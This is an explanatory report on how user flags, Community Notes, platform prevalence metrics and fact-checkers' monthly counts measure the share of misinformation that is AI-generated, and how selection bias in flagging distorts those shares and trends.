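# User flags, fact-checks and moderation reports as measures of how common harmful AI-generated content is

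## What is counted: flags, reports and prevalence

Published figures on harmful AI-generated content are often based on flags. A flag is any signal from a person that a piece of content is false, harmful or synthetic, such as an in-app report, a proposed note on a post, or a tip to a fact-checker or hotline. Platforms, fact-checking organisations and hotlines count the flags they receive, or the cases they take on, and publish a total or a percentage. Researchers can instead draw an audit sample, picking posts or views at random from a defined pool, and have reviewers judge each one.

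These methods can give results that look incompatible but are both correct, because they count different things. *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025), a monthly brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), reported that 12% of the fact-checks EDMO's network published in October 2025 concerned AI-generated content. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which used a sample weighted by views, found that 24% of the misinformation on TikTok that month was AI-generated.

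### Posts, views, misleading items and people

Prevalence is the share of all content, or of all views, that a given kind of harmful content accounts for. A figure based on views is called exposure-weighted. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 posts go up in a day and ten of them are misleading. Prevalence by posts is 1%, but if one of the ten draws half of the day's views, prevalence by views is at least 50%.

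Facebook and Instagram weight their figures by how often content is viewed. Meta's *Prevalence*, which describes the company's method, explains that one violating post may be seen a million times and another not at all, and that Meta assumes harm is proportional to views. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views showed violating content. The measurement excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

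Two exposure-weighted figures may still have different denominators. Meta divides by all views. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that leads a measurement project in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, counts only content on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It then excludes content its fact-checkers consider irrelevant, such as sport or recipes. On that basis, the prevalence of misinformation on TikTok was about 25%, which does not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok was misinformation.

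The AI share is the fraction of misleading or harmful items that are AI-generated. It is not a prevalence, because its denominator contains only misleading or harmful items. Both of the October percentages are AI shares. An AI share can rise while the amount of AI-generated content stays the same. If 10 of 100 misleading posts are AI-generated and the number of other misleading posts falls from 90 to 45, the AI share rises from 10% to 18%. Multiplying an AI share by the prevalence of misleading content in the same pool gives the prevalence of AI-generated misleading content. For TikTok, 24% of 25% is 6%, so AI-generated misinformation made up roughly 6% of the relevant content that users saw on those five topics.

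None of these shares measures how many people were harmed, since an image can badly hurt someone with very few views and a hoax can get ten thousand views without affecting anyone. Surveys instead ask people whether they have been victims. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) draws on household surveys in 11 countries, with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each. Scaled up to national populations, the answers imply that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. That estimate includes children whose classmates made such images and shared them in private chats, which Meta's prevalence does not count.

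### "AI-generated", "misleading" and "harmful"

The categories "AI-generated", "misleading" and "harmful" overlap only in part. In one misleading YouTube video from Science Feedback's sample, an AI-generated avatar called "Dr. Isabela Navarro" told viewers that honey can increase testosterone in humans. The claim would have been just as unfounded from a human actor, so how much of the harm comes from the AI is debatable, but the video counts in full towards the AI share. A post claiming that lemon detoxifies the body misleads people without any AI. A sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts even if every viewer knows that it is fake. A lot of AI-generated video is simply absurd or funny.

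EDMO describes a more awkward case. People post "AI slop", such as synthetic videos of an animal rescuing a baby, to earn money from engagement. These videos deceive anyone who takes them for real, but it is hard to say whom they harm. Fact-checkers still write articles about them, and those articles count toward the 12%.

Changing the definition of harm can change a figure as much as a real change in content can. Science Feedback counted misinformation separately from borderline content, which supports a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood, and from abusive content such as hate speech. The figure for TikTok was 25% for misinformation alone and 43% with borderline and abusive content included.

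"AI-generated" also tends to mean "recognisably AI-generated". Science Feedback's fact-checkers looked for AI only in images and videos, because AI-written text is much harder to identify by eye. The AI share is still a percentage of misinformation in all formats, so a misleading text post written by a chatbot is included in the total but not counted as AI-generated.

### From exposure to a published count

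An item can enter a flag-based count only if someone sees it, notices that something is wrong with it and chooses to report it. A reviewer must then take up the report and agree with it. Depending on the system, the reviewer is a moderator, a fact-checker or a crowd of other users. In Community Notes, a system on X that Meta later copied, users write notes on posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Finally, an organisation must include the case in the figures it publishes.

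If N harmful items are in circulation, then

expected count = N × P(seen) × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(upheld on review) × P(published)

where each probability assumes that the item has passed the step before. The product of the five probabilities is the flag probability: the chance that a given harmful item enters the count.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the count shrinks. Suppose 10,000 harmful items are in circulation. People see 80% of them, notice something wrong with half of those, and report one in ten of the items they notice. Reviewers uphold half of the reported items, and half of the upheld cases appear in the published figures. That leaves 100 items, a flag probability of 1%. If people then start to report one in five of the items they notice, the count doubles to 200, even though the same 10,000 items are in circulation.

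Surveys give some idea of how many people see harmful content without reporting it. In a 2025 survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, 47% of UK children aged 11 to 17 ignored or scrolled past harmful content (Lisbon Council, *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*). The proportion who told an adult rose from 10% to 15% after new duties under the Online Safety Act took effect. Some of those adults may then report the content, which would raise report counts even if children saw the same content as before.

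A type of content can attract fewer flags than others and still do better at review. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), a study of Community Notes, found that AI-generated videos received fewer notes per post than other misleading videos, and that their first note took longer to appear (11.3 hours against 9.1). Yet raters reached consensus with a probability of 0.362 for AI-generated videos, compared with about 0.30 for the other categories. These comparisons cover only posts that already had a note, so they don't show how many misleading AI videos never get one. Those videos probably account for most of the undercount.

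The formula is too simple in at least two ways. One is that it assumes each item is counted once, but EDMO counts articles, and several organisations may write about the same hoax. In October 2025, fact-checkers in eight countries came across the same false story about Hamburg banning music lessons in public schools.

Flag counts can also include false alarms. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members try to tell synthetic media from real. Members mistook real content for AI more often than the reverse, by 2.3 to 1 on one category of post, and the bias on real posts grew over the year. Harmless items vastly outnumber harmful ones on most platforms, so even a low rate of false flags can produce more false flags than correct ones unless reviewers remove them.

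A report count, a published total of reports or moderation actions that is not based on a random sample, gives only the product of N, the number of violations, and the flag probability. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) gives the example of hate speech takedowns, which could rise because of more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. If a platform also knows the prevalence of hate speech, measured as a share of posts, it can multiply that by the total number of posts to get N. Dividing takedowns by N then gives recall, the fraction of violations on which the platform acted, which is the same as the flag probability averaged over all violations.

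City governments that rely on residents to report local problems also don't know how many problems occur or how readily residents report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports in place of an outside measure. Once one resident has reported an incident, the city knows it occurred, and further reports show how readily people in that area report problems.

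### When AI-generated items are easier or harder to flag

A low flag probability can bias an estimate of the AI share only if some content is more likely to be flagged than other content.

Suppose that a fraction q of the N harmful items are AI-generated. Let f be the flag probability of any other harmful item, and let an AI-generated item be k times as likely to enter the count, so that its flag probability is kf. On average the count will then contain N × q × kf AI-generated items and N × (1 − q) × f others. Dividing the AI-generated items by the total makes both N and f cancel:

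flagged AI share = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

When k is 1, this reduces to q. A network of fact-checkers that catches only one hoax in a thousand will still get the AI share right on average if it catches AI-generated hoaxes at the same rate as the rest. When k is not 1, the flagged share has selection bias, the error that arises when different kinds of items have different flag probabilities. Collecting more flags does not reduce this bias if k stays the same, because f is not in the formula.

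If the true AI share is 5% and k is 3, the numerator is 0.15, the denominator is 0.15 + 0.95 = 1.10, and the AI share of flagged content is 13.6%.

The consequences for trends are worse. Suppose people post 100,000 harmful items a year, 5,000 of them AI-generated, and f is 1%. In the first year k is 1, so the count contains 50 AI-generated items and 950 others. Then a news scare, or a new "AI-generated" option in the reporting menu, makes people three times as likely to flag AI-generated items. The next year's count contains 150 of them and the same 950 others. The AI share has risen from 5% to 13.6%, which looks like a near-tripling of AI content, although people posted the same amount. The total has risen only from 1,000 to 1,100, so the change in flagging would be hard to detect from the total alone.

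By the same arithmetic, the flagged share can stay flat while the true share grows. If the true share rises from 5% to 13.6% while synthetic video becomes harder to spot and k falls from 3 to 1, the flagged share stays at 13.6%.

How far the flagged share strays depends on q as well as k:

| True AI share (q) | Flagged share, k = 0.5 | Flagged share, k = 1 | Flagged share, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
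| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 20% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |

When AI-generated items are rare, the flagged share is off by a factor of nearly k. As these items become more common, the factor shrinks, but the gap in percentage points can grow.

There is no reason to expect k to be above 1 in general. It is the product of the ratios between AI-generated and other items at each step of the chain. For the videos in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, the ratio at the consensus step is about 1.2, in favour of AI-generated items. But notes on the AI-generated videos are sparser and slower, which suggests a ratio below 1 earlier in the chain.

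### The parallel with recorded crime

A k of 3 is plausible. In the United States, victims reported 73% of robberies to the police but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the national survey of victims described in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. If the two types of crime were equally common, robberies would make up about three quarters of the reported cases.

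Reports and prevalence can also move in opposite directions. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys people in England and Wales about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In the year to June 2026, the survey showed 36% less violence than a decade earlier. But police-recorded violence has increased greatly since 2015, mainly because the police got better at recording it. The ONS calls police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends".

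Facebook's outside advisers also likened its prevalence metrics to crime measurement, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, a summary of their review for the company (Plumb, 2019). They recommended adding equivalents of other measures that law enforcement looks at, including how many crimes it knows about and how many it may have missed.

Still, the ONS prefers police data to its own survey for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons. Police records give more insight into rarer and more serious crimes, some of which the survey covers poorly or not at all. Samples of online content have a similar weakness. For the rarest violations, Meta often finds too few cases to estimate prevalence and can give only an upper limit.

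## What users flag: Community Notes and in-app reports

X publishes nearly the whole record of Community Notes, including the notes contributors propose, the ratings others give them, and whether each note ever appears on the post. Outsiders can therefore follow a flag from when it is written to when it is counted, which they can't do with an ordinary report to a platform's moderators. Two research groups have used X's files to estimate what share of misleading content is AI-generated. One estimated 7.3%, and the other estimated 12.8% for videos and 16.3% for images. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted.

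### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Most people on X can't write notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors need an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once their rating score reaches 5. The score rises when their rating matches a note's final status, so people who tend to agree with the final status get to write sooner. A representative of X told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the programme had 800,000 contributors worldwide, according to openparliament.ca. The conditions in Meta's *Community Notes* are similar, with a minimum age of 18.

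A Community Notes writer marks a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources. The note starts with the status "needs more ratings". Before it can appear on the post, it needs at least five ratings and agreement between raters who usually disagree. Its status locks after two weeks. Notes that defend a post as accurate can't appear, however helpful raters find them.

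By October 1, 2026, contributors had written 3,133,544 Community Notes, of which 267,538 (8.5%) had the status "helpful" (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). In about a fifth of all notes, contributors said that the post was not misleading, so those notes could never qualify as "helpful". Without them, the proportion is about 10.6%.

The published share is similar when counting posts instead of notes. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed the notes written up to July 2025. Of the roughly 1.28 million posts with at least one note, about 134,000, or 10.5%, had a published one. The paper also reports that raters reached a verdict on 11.5% of notes, but that includes verdicts of "not helpful", so it is not a display rate.

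In the same data, the most prolific 10% of writers wrote 58% of all notes, and the top 1% wrote 28%. Authorship has become less concentrated since late 2023, but a few people's interests can still change a statistic. If the top 1% switched a tenth of their notes from other subjects to AI-generated images, the share of proposed notes about such images would rise by almost three percentage points, even if what people posted on X stayed the same. Some of the writers are now AI systems, which X has allowed to write notes since July 2025, as *Needs More Ratings* (2026) mentions.

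Not every note corrects a falsehood. On about 69% of posts with several notes, the writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues think that many contributors use notes to argue with each other. Counting only displayed notes, rather than all proposed notes, excludes most of these arguments, but it also leaves out about nine in ten of the posts that someone thought worth a note.

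### The AI share among displayed notes

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) used only notes rated helpful, which are the ones X displays. Between January 2023 and January 2025 there were 94,343 of these, on 82,076 posts.

To find the AI-generated posts, the researchers gave the text of each note to a language model, Google's Gemma 3, and asked whether the post contained AI-generated content. They did not give the model the post itself at this stage. A post counted as AI-generated if the model's output was yes for at least one of the post's helpful notes, which was the case for 6,024 posts, or 7.3%. The researchers did not rely on the box that note writers tick when a post contains manipulated images or video, because writers also tick it for conventional editing. Only about a third of the posts with a tick turned out to be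 AI-generated, and nearly two fifths of the AI-generated posts had no tick.

As a check, three trained coders picked the post that seemed more likely to be AI-generated from each of 100 pairs. On average they agreed with the model 92% of the time. This suggests that the labels are informative, but it doesn't show what share of the 76,052 posts labelled as not AI-generated were in fact AI-generated. That share matters a lot when AI-generated posts are rare. If it were 1%, the overall AI share would be 8.3%.

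The AI-generated posts were more likely than the other misleading posts to have an image, video or animation (87% against 70%). They were more often about entertainment (19% against 10%) and less often about health (4% against 11%). Gemma rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. People may use AI mostly for jokes and spectacle, or users may notice the obvious fakes while the convincing ones never get a note. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce the same sample.

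Drolsbach and colleagues also found that AI-generated misinformation tends to come from smaller and younger accounts. The accounts that posted it had 596,000 followers on average, compared with 882,000 for the rest, though a few very large accounts raise both averages. Their average age was 6.9 years, compared with 8.3 for the rest.

Despite the smaller followings, the AI-generated posts got 40% more views on average. Some of this difference reflects the topic, the type of media and other features of the post or account. After adjusting for these, the researchers still found 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. The unadjusted averages imply that AI-generated posts made up 7.3% of the misleading posts but drew about 10% of the views.

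I would expect some of this apparent virality to come from selection.

If people are slower to recognise AI-generated posts, those posts have to reach more viewers before anyone writes a note, so the ones that get notes will look more viral than AI-generated posts in general. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that first notes arrive later on AI-generated images and videos. The result is therefore solid for posts with displayed notes but much less certain for misleading posts as a whole.

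### The AI share among notes about images and video

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (April 2026) introduced CONVEX, a dataset built from proposed notes, whether or not X displayed them. The researchers took the 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading. They kept those whose text contained words such as "photo" or "footage", then retrieved the posts and dropped any that were no longer accessible. This left 66,135 note-post pairs about images and 86,131 about videos.

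They sorted the pairs into three categories: real media with a misleading caption, edited media and AI-generated media. Each pair got one label from a keyword search of the note and another from Gemma 3, which was given the note, the post and the media. When the two labels disagreed, the researchers ran Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint and used the majority label. They checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with the AI-generated label for 91% of images and 87% of videos.

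Misleading captions were the most common problem, at 60.2% of image pairs and 75.6% of video pairs. AI-generated media made up 16.3% of image pairs and 12.8% of video pairs.

| | Drolsbach and colleagues | *The Synthetic Media Shift* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to January 2025 | January 2021 to January 2026 |
| Notes | Displayed notes only | All proposed notes that call a post misleading |
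| Posts | With or without media | Only if the note mentions an image or video |
| Unit | Posts | Pairs of a note and a post |
| Basis of the AI label | Text of the note | Note, post and media |
| AI share | 7.3% | 16.3% of image pairs, 12.8% of video pairs |

Part of the gap arises because the two datasets include different kinds of posts. Nearly a third of the non-AI posts in the sample of displayed notes had no media, while CONVEX largely excluded text-only posts. Restricting the displayed-notes sample to posts with images, or to posts with videos, raises its AI share from 7.3% to about 9%.

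CONVEX is narrower still, because it leaves out posts with media if the note doesn't mention the media. For example, it excludes a genuine photo of a minister posted with a made-up unemployment figure if the note corrects only the figure. This removes a lot of ordinary misinformation from the denominator but few AI-generated images, since a note about a fake image will usually mention the image. The roughly 21,800 AI-generated pairs in CONVEX equal only 1.2% of the 1.8 million notes that the researchers started from. That percentage is too low as an AI share, because it treats every inaccessible post and every note without a keyword as not AI-generated, but it shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result.

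CONVEX also covers an extra year, in which image and video generators became better and easier to get. Of the 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 that the researchers used to test detection software, 1,524 dated from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. About half therefore came from 2025, which the study of displayed notes barely covers. The number of notes on AI-generated videos also jumped after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Some of this growth may come from people flagging more.

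The labelling method probably widens the gap. In CONVEX, only 61% of notes on AI-generated images and 53% of those on AI-generated videos mentioned AI or an AI tool. Other notes might point out, for example, that the building in the picture doesn't exist. A model that reads only the note can miss such cases, which a model that also sees the picture might catch.

Keeping only the notes that X displays should raise the AI share of videos and makes little difference for images, so X's display rule is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Posts with AI-generated videos were more likely to reach consensus, and raters found 81% of the notes on them helpful, compared with 71% for other misleading videos.

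Counting post-note pairs instead of posts also lowers the AI shares slightly. A post with three notes appears three times in CONVEX, and AI-generated posts get slightly fewer notes each. If each post counted once, the AI shares would be roughly 17% for images and 15% for videos.

CONVEX's percentages are probably higher mainly because it covers an extra year and includes only notes about media. Plotting 7.3% and 16.3% as successive points in time would show AI-generated misinformation more than doubling, but some of that increase comes from leaving out text.

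### Which posts attract notes

Community Notes contributors don't pick posts at random. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) compares them with people on the same platform who "snope", which means replying to a post with a link to a professional fact-check from a site such as Snopes. The comparison covers the American pilot of Community Notes, from January 2021 to October 2022, and includes only posts that were still online in February 2023.

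Note writers went for much bigger targets:

| Posts that users flagged | With Community Notes | By snoping |
|---|---|---|
| Average followers of the author | 3.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Flags on posts by verified users | 62% | 27% |
| Flags on posts that start a conversation | 86% | 44% |
| Average likes | 28,519 | 6,089 |

Only 581 of the posts that either group checked, or 0.9%, appeared in both samples. The two groups reached the same verdict on 80% of those posts. They mostly agreed about what was misleading but checked different posts, so estimates of the AI share from the two samples would be based on almost entirely different content.

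If contributors still prefer to write notes on posts from large accounts, Community Notes will tend to miss AI-generated posts, which come from smaller accounts. That would push k, the flag probability of AI-generated items relative to others, below 1. But the evidence on note requests below suggests that contributors also prefer posts with media, and this may raise k. Nobody can work out the net effect from notes alone.

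Another way to test which posts get notes is to start from posts that professionals have already checked. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an analysis for the publication Indicator, examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York.

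Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with Community Notes as it did under its former US fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's and needs time to establish itself. The first claim may well be true, and it is compatible with the 3.0%, because a crowd can write twice as many corrections as the professionals did and still write nearly all of them on other posts. A platform's switch from fact-checkers to notes therefore changes which content a measurement counts, even if the total goes up.

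The notes themselves also differ from fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 helpful notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context. Meta's public dashboard links to only about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours, but Mantzarlis found a data feed behind it that seemed to contain all of that day's helpful notes. A researcher could use such a feed to repeat the study of displayed notes on Meta's platforms, but not to repeat CONVEX, which needs the notes that were never displayed.

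### Requests and reports from ordinary users

Since July 2024, X has let any account with a verified phone number request a note on a post, even if the user can't write notes. These requests are similar to in-app reports, except that X publishes the data.

In the ten months to May 20, 2025, about 1.7 million X users made 5.9 million requests for Community Notes on 2.4 million posts, or about 3.5 requests per user, according to *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At the time, a post needed five requests before X alerted its top note writers. Only 6.3% of the requested posts got that many, but they attracted more than half of all requests.

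A threshold like this favours widely seen posts out of proportion to their views. Suppose that one viewer in 100,000 requests a note on a certain kind of misleading post, and that viewers act independently. A post with a million views gets ten requests on average and has a 97% chance of reaching five. A post with 100,000 views gets one request on average and has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five. A hundred posts of the smaller size would get as many views in total as ten of the larger ones, but would hardly ever trigger an alert.

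Chuai and colleagues then looked at 98,685 English-language posts that had reached the threshold. Contributors wrote notes on 53.6% of them, though the researchers estimate that requests prompted only about 12%. Posts with images or video had 23% higher odds of getting a note than text posts, after adjusting for other characteristics. Political posts had 29% lower odds than non-political ones. Contributors also favoured posts that GPT-4.1 rated as more misleading. So even among posts that many users had flagged, contributors' choices about which ones to write notes on added a further bias. Their preference for images and video probably makes AI-generated content more likely to be counted.

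People also raise doubts by asking Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post is true. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of such questions from January and February 2026 and checked whether the same posts had received Community Notes. Of 29,294 posts, 15.6% had received a note, displayed or not, and 3.3% had a displayed one. Among the posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note. A count based on displayed notes would therefore miss 93% of these posts, even though someone had publicly questioned each one.

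The 7.0% depends on Grok's verdicts, which are fallible. When another AI model checked a sample of posts, it agreed with about 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts. The 7.0% is also well below the 20.5% for posts that AFP had checked, possibly because fact-checkers choose more prominent posts.

Counting every question as a flag would be a poor measure of misinformation, though, because about half of the flagged posts would be false alarms. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Review removes many of these, since only 1.6% of them had a displayed note, but it also removes most of the posts that Grok judged false.

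Few of these users seemed to be asking about AI. Only 5% of the questions that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, and that includes old footage and conventional editing. Nearly 90% were about the facts in a post. The two categories are hard to separate, since someone who asks "is this true?" under an AI-generated video of an explosion could be asking about the video or the event. Still, CONVEX's 12.8% and 16.3% describe notes about images and video, and the questions to Grok suggest that these are a small part of what people question on X.

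Requests and questions to Grok show who raised a doubt, but not how many people saw the same post, recognised a problem and did nothing. To calculate a reporting rate, a platform would have to ask a random sample of users what they had seen and whether they reported it, then check the answers against its own logs. Surveys such as Ofcom's of UK children include only the questions, not the check against logs. They also don't separate AI-generated content from the rest, so they can't supply a value for k.

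In-app reports matter most for content that Community Notes handles badly. A note tells readers that a post is misleading, but someone shown in a sexual deepfake needs the platform to remove the post. Removed posts are also missing from research that depends on retrieving posts later. CONVEX excluded deleted posts and those from suspended accounts, and 11.5% of the posts that users had asked Grok about were no longer available by August 2026. Some of those posts had been deleted or made private by the people who posted them. But when moderators remove the most harmful posts first, estimates of the AI-generated share based on notes describe the milder content that remains.

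## What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers can look into only a small fraction of the false claims that circulate online. In October 2025, the 32 organisations behind EDMO's monthly brief published 1,722 fact-checking articles, about 54 each. The claims they select and publish on make up the fact-check queue, and EDMO's AI share is a share of that queue. It was 12% in October 2025, 20% in March 2026 and 11% in May. The swing probably came partly from what people posted and partly from what fact-checkers were busy with.

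### How a claim enters the queue

Many fact-checkers take tips from readers. As with notes, crude fakes are probably more likely to be reported than convincing ones, because a tip depends on someone having doubts. But a strange video also raises doubts much more easily than a misleading unemployment figure does. Tips could therefore raise or lower k, the flag probability of AI-generated items relative to others.

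Fact-checkers also search platforms with tools that pick up fast-spreading posts or particular keywords. Sorting posts by engagement over-represents AI-generated ones if they tend to get more views than other misleading posts, as Drolsbach and colleagues found on X. Keyword searches probably under-represent them, because they match text and a synthetic clip may have a one-word caption or none.

Editors then drop most of the candidates. They usually consider how many people have seen a claim and what could happen if people believe it, and they favor claims that are in the news. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes people using AI to make money from breaking news, with fake footage of protests in Iran and of heavy snow in Kamchatka. Fact-checkers are already working on the stories these fakes are about. An AI-generated video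 unrelated to the news, such as one about a miracle cure, can circulate for a year without ever being urgent to check.

A claim must also be checkable. A reverse image search will often find the original of a genuine photo with a false caption. An AI-generated image has no original, so the fact-checker has to look for visible errors, trace the image to the account that made it or find a watermark. In July 2026 the Irish outlet The Journal debunked a picture of a man almost being sucked out of a Ryanair plane window. According to EDMO Ireland (2026), an OpenAI tool helped by detecting SynthID, a digital watermark, in the image. AI-generated images are easier to check if their generator adds a watermark. If more companies added watermarks, AI-generated images could make up a larger share of fact-checks even if people posted no more of these images than before.

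Staff time limits what fact-checkers can check. In the months covered by the table below, the organisations published between 39 and 54 articles each on average. An outlet that has to publish regularly may prefer a fake it can debunk in an hour to a claim about welfare spending that takes a week of phone calls. It would then be more likely to check AI-generated items that have a watermark or show a hand with six fingers than ones that need forensic analysis.

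Funding also affects what fact-checkers choose to check. Meta's fact-checking programme pays organisations to rate posts on its platforms and gives them a list of suspect posts, based partly on user reports. The programme exempts posts by politicians. The money therefore draws fact-checkers away from speeches and towards viral posts by other people, many of which contain images or video, and this shift probably raises k.

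In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, and Community Notes replaced it that April. American fact-checkers lost both the income and the list of suspect posts at once, so any series of US fact-checks that spans April 2025 has a break in it. European fact-checkers have also worried about losing platform support. Hyphen's *How social media fuelled the deadly Ceuta migration crisis* (2026) quotes Stephan Mündges, coordinator of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, as saying that tech companies have "disengaged from countering misinformation" over the past two years.

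### Fact-checks before 2025

In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) analysed 135,838 fact-checks and found that AI-generated content was rare in those from before spring 2023. Such content was probably uncommon at the time, rather than missed by fact-checkers, because few people had tools that could make a convincing image.

In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024), Meta stated that AI content made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation around major elections that year, including those in the US, India and the EU. This is an AI share, since the denominator is all the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on Meta's platforms. But the numerator includes only AI content about elections, politics and social topics.

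Comparing Meta's "less than 1%" with EDMO's 12% a year later overstates the growth in AI-generated fakes, because Meta's figure counts only political ones and EDMO's percentages include AI-generated content on any subject. Suppose fact-checkers rated 10,000 posts as misinformation, of which 90 were political AI fakes and another 200 were AI-generated investment scams and animal rescues. Meta's method would give 0.9%, but the AI share of all the rated posts would be 2.9%. AI-generated fakes almost certainly did become more common, but by less than the comparison suggests.

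### EDMO's monthly figures

EDMO collects its figures with a questionnaire in which each fact-checking organisation reports on its own articles. The questionnaire now goes to more than 70 organisations, some of them outside the EU, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). The figures below are for the EU and Norway only.

| Month | Organisations | Fact-checks | On AI-generated content | AI share |
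|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12.2% |
| November 2025 | 32 | 1,486 | 205 | 13.8% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 15.7% |
| January 2026 | 34 | 1,633 | 325 | 19.9% |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | 211 | 16.8% |
| March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | 338 | 20.0% |
| April 2026 | 34 | 1,644 | 236 | 14.4% |
| May 2026 | 32 | 1,558 | 175 | 11.2% |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15.4% |
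| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15.4% |

October, February and June had almost the same number of AI-related articles (210, 211 and 210), but the AI share was 12% in October, 17% in February and 15% in June because the number of other articles changed. EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025) reported a record AI share for November, although there were five fewer AI-related articles than in October. The share rose because the number of other articles fell by 231.

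The contributing organisations also change from month to month. December's total comes from 38 organisations, the most in the table, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). Seven of the 34 that contributed in January are missing from the February list in EDMO's *La désinformation utilise les JO d'hiver pour diffuser des fausses nouvelles anti-ukrainiennes* (2026), including the German news agency dpa and EFE Verifica, the fact-checking service of the Spanish agency EFE. Five others joined. The number of AI-related articles fell by 35% from January to February, but without a breakdown by organisation, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the change in contributors. Comparing only the organisations that contributed in both months would remove this effect, and EDMO presumably has the data to do so.

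The fall in the spring looks more substantial. Between March and May, AI-related articles fell 48%, from 338 to 175, while the total fell only 8%. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggested two possible causes in April: the lack of a big crisis and the closure of OpenAI's video app Sora. The closure would have reduced the supply of fakes, and a quiet month could also change which claims editors pick. EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) reported another fall in May. In June the count rose to 210, which EDMO attributed mainly to AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup. Sora was still closed then, so news events seem to explain more of the pattern than the app does.

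EDMO's wording has also shifted slightly. In October 2025 it counted articles that "addressed the use of this technology in disinformation", but since December it has described the content itself as created or manipulated with AI. The difference matters for cases such as the March 2026 rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. People shared real footage of Netanyahu and claimed that it was AI-generated. A fact-check of that claim is about AI, but the video isn't AI-generated, so two organisations might fill in the questionnaire differently.

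### Ceuta and crowding out

Over two days in late July 2026, an estimated 72,000 people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish enclave in North Africa, and at least 100 died (Molnar and Carolan, 2026, *How Disinformation Fueled the Latest Ceuta Mass Crossing*). Before the crossing, social media posts had told young people in Morocco that a Spanish court ruling had opened the border.

Fact-checkers turned to the crisis quickly. On August 11 the EFCSN (2026), the network that Mündges coordinates, opened two kinds of emergency grant for checking disinformation during events like this one. It also stepped up its cooperation with Meta and TikTok so that fact-checkers could flag harmful posts about people in and around Ceuta. These efforts made each false claim about Ceuta more likely to be flagged, regardless of how many such claims there were.

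EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) puts immigration's share of EU fact-checks at 14% in September, eight points lower than in August, which implies an August share of about 22%. The share involving AI fell in August and then recovered to 15% in September.

The AI-related share of fact-checks could have fallen in August without fact-checkers writing fewer articles about AI-generated fakes, so the drop doesn't show that people posted fewer of them. EDMO's September report doesn't give the number of AI-related articles for August. In September, fact-checkers published 1,525 articles, of which 235 were AI-related and 218 were about immigration. If we treat that as a normal month and add articles about Ceuta, none of them AI-related, until immigration makes up 22% of the total, we need about 151 extra articles. This lowers the AI-related share from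 15.4% to 14.0%, although the number of AI-related articles is still 235.

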